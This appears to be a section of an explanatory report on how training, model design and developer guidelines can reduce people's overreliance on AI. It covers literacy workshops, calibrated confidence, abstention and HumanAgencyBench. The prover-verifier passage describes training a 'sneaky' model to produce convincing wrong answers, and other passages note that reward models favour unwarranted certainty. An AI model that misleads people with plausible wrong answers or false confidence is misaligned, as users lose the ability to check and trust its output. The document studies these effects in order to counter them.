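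Practice may be more useful than reading. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. Some attended a two-hour workshop, where they learned why language models make mistakes, then practised judging answers, rewriting prompts and asking follow-up questions. Two days later, the pupils solved science problems with a chatbot. After using a prompt that left out important information, pupils from the workshop asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. The workshop group's final answers were also modestly better.

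This is better evidence than most that the effects of training can last beyond the session, though it covers only two days. The school assigned whole classes by timetable instead of at random, and 27 pupils who had attended the workshop missed the test. The study also did not measure how often pupils accepted wrong answers or rejected right ones.

*Learning to evaluate generative AI advice* (Xiong, 2026) describes a larger trial designed to test whether training lasts. It involved 480 students in 24 classes at vocational colleges in Chongqing, randomised by class. Over four weekly sessions, some students learned a procedure for making decisions, with prompts that were gradually removed. They later had to judge ten pieces of AI advice, some of it wrong, without the prompts. Xiong registered the trial in August 2026, after it had finished, and the registration contains no results.

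Questionnaires about AI literacy are a poor substitute for such tests. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who trained by playing the role of a language model scored higher on AI literacy than a control group, but rated themselves no better at recognising when an AI was trying to persuade them. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) found no correlation between computer science students' self-reported AI literacy and how they relied on AI. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports research in which people with higher AI literacy were less accurate in judging how well they had done with an AI's help. A bank that wants to know whether a course worked would learn more by slipping known errors into the loan officers' cases a few months later.

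### Training models to write checkable answers

Developers can also train a model to write answers that people find easier to check. In prover-verifier training, one model (the prover) writes solutions and a weaker one (the verifier) judges them. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tested a version of this on school maths problems in 2024. The training repeats four steps:

1. The prover writes solutions to problems with known answers. Sometimes its instructions are to be helpful, and sometimes they are to be sneaky, by writing a wrong solution that looks right.
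2. The developers use the known answers to train the verifier to predict which solutions are right.
3. They reward the helpful prover for right solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover for wrong solutions that convince it.
4. The provers write new solutions, and the developers train the verifier again on these.

The verifier is weak on purpose, because if it could easily solve the problems itself, the prover would not have to explain its steps clearly. Training on the sneaky solutions teaches the verifier not to accept a solution just because it looks like good mathematics. Training on human approval can reward a convincing wrong answer, but here the helpful prover gets no reward for one.

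Kirchner's group found that training a model only for right answers could make its solutions harder to follow. People with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging those of a less heavily trained model. With prover-verifier training, people became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although the prover itself lost some accuracy. But they became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. The method therefore also produces a model that is good at misleading people, which a developer would have to keep out of the product.

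School maths suits this method because every problem has a known answer. Zhu's more recent tests on competition maths suggest that ordinary training doesn't have the same benefit. For the loan officer's system, a developer could treat past loans as problems with known answers. But a loan can be a reasonable risk and still go bad, and nobody knows whether the applicants the bank refused would have repaid.

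### Training models to express doubt

A model could also warn the reader when it is likely to be wrong, but current training often works against this. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, review research showing that people take plain statements as confident ones, that human raters often prefer confident answers whether or not they are right, and that reward models tend to favour certainty over accuracy. They suggest rewards that account for unwarranted certainty.

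One way to do this is to have the model state its confidence as a number from 0 to 1, and to subtract a penalty from its reward:

penalty = (stated confidence − outcome)²

The penalty is the square of the difference between the model's stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose a model gets 70% of a certain kind of question right. If it always states a confidence of 1, its average penalty is 0.3. If it always states 0.7, the penalty is 0.09 for a right answer and 0.49 for a wrong one, which averages 0.21. No other number gives a lower average, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right.

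Confidence that matches accuracy in this way can still be useless. A system that is right on 90% of loan applications could assign 90% confidence to every one and be perfectly calibrated, but the officer would not know which cases to check. The system would be much more useful if it assigned 98% to four-fifths of the applications and 58% to the rest, and was right that often in each group. Its overall accuracy would be the same, but 84% of its errors would be in the second group.

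People respond to expressions of doubt. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites an experiment in which users relied less on wrong answers when the AI's output included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", although the effect depended on the wording. People also respond to uninformative doubt, as Sun's participants did, so a model that hedged everything would cause them to reject more right answers too. Showing the AI's confidence with its verdict can backfire when the verdict is wrong, as it did in Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiment.

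A model that is very unsure could decline to answer. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested how this affects people's acceptance of the advice a model does give. Participants made a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that either advised on all of them or advised on only some and told participants so. The researchers chose at random when the AI would withhold advice, so the quality of the advice was the same in both groups.

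People who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted more of the advice when the AI was sometimes silent, while others tended to accept less. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the increase to a lighter mental burden, because confident people have to keep comparing each recommendation with their own view. When the AI always gave advice, the confident group accepted less of it as the session went on, but occasional silence reduced this decline. All of the advice was appropriate, so accepting more of it meant less underreliance. The experiment can't show whether the same people would also have accepted more bad advice.

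### What developers ask of their models

In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to encourage independent thinking instead of reliance on Claude, but accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want a lesson in how to write it, but someone who has said they want to improve their skills should get a different kind of help.

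In the 2025 versions of its equivalent document, the Model Spec, OpenAI asked its models to help users make their own best decisions, avoid flattering them, and express uncertainty when it could affect what a user does.

In 2025, Sturgeon and colleagues built HumanAgencyBench, which tests some of the behaviour that such guidelines cover. It measures, among other things, whether a model asks clarifying questions, encourages learning and leaves important decisions to the user. They found that models of the time gave low to moderate support to users' agency. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding manipulation of users' values. These results are only indirect evidence of whether models follow the guidelines, because the test isn't based on either company's document and both companies have released newer models since. The test also scores what the model writes, so it can't show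 whether users think for themselves afterwards.

### Quick answers or prompts to think

A model that encourages people to think will sometimes have to delay the answer they asked for, which may be good for them. In randomised trials, people who had used an AI for 10 to 15 minutes and then lost access to it did much worse, and gave up more often, than people who had worked without one. But users don't always want to practise a skill, and they may give a low rating to a response that asks a question instead of answering theirs. If developers train the model on those ratings, it will learn to stop asking questions.

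The better choice depends partly on what the person is trying to do. A student who gets a finished proof misses the practice of working it out, while a loan officer with 60 applications to process mainly needs the right decisions. But the officer could still benefit from an occasional question. Suppose that answering one takes 2 minutes and raises the officer's chance of catching an error by 20 percentage points, and that an uncaught error wastes 100 minutes. The question is then worth asking when the chance of an error is above 10%. If the system is wrong on 5% of applications, asking a question on every application would take 2 minutes each time and save an average of 1. On applications where the chance of an error is 20%, each question would save an average of 4 minutes.

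A model can be this selective only if its confidence is a good guide to its errors, so training it to express doubt accurately would also improve the timing of its interruptions. Someone still has to want those interruptions, and the bank has a reason to because it loses money when an officer approves a bad loan. People who use a chatbot on their own usually have to tell it to ask them questions instead of giving them answers.
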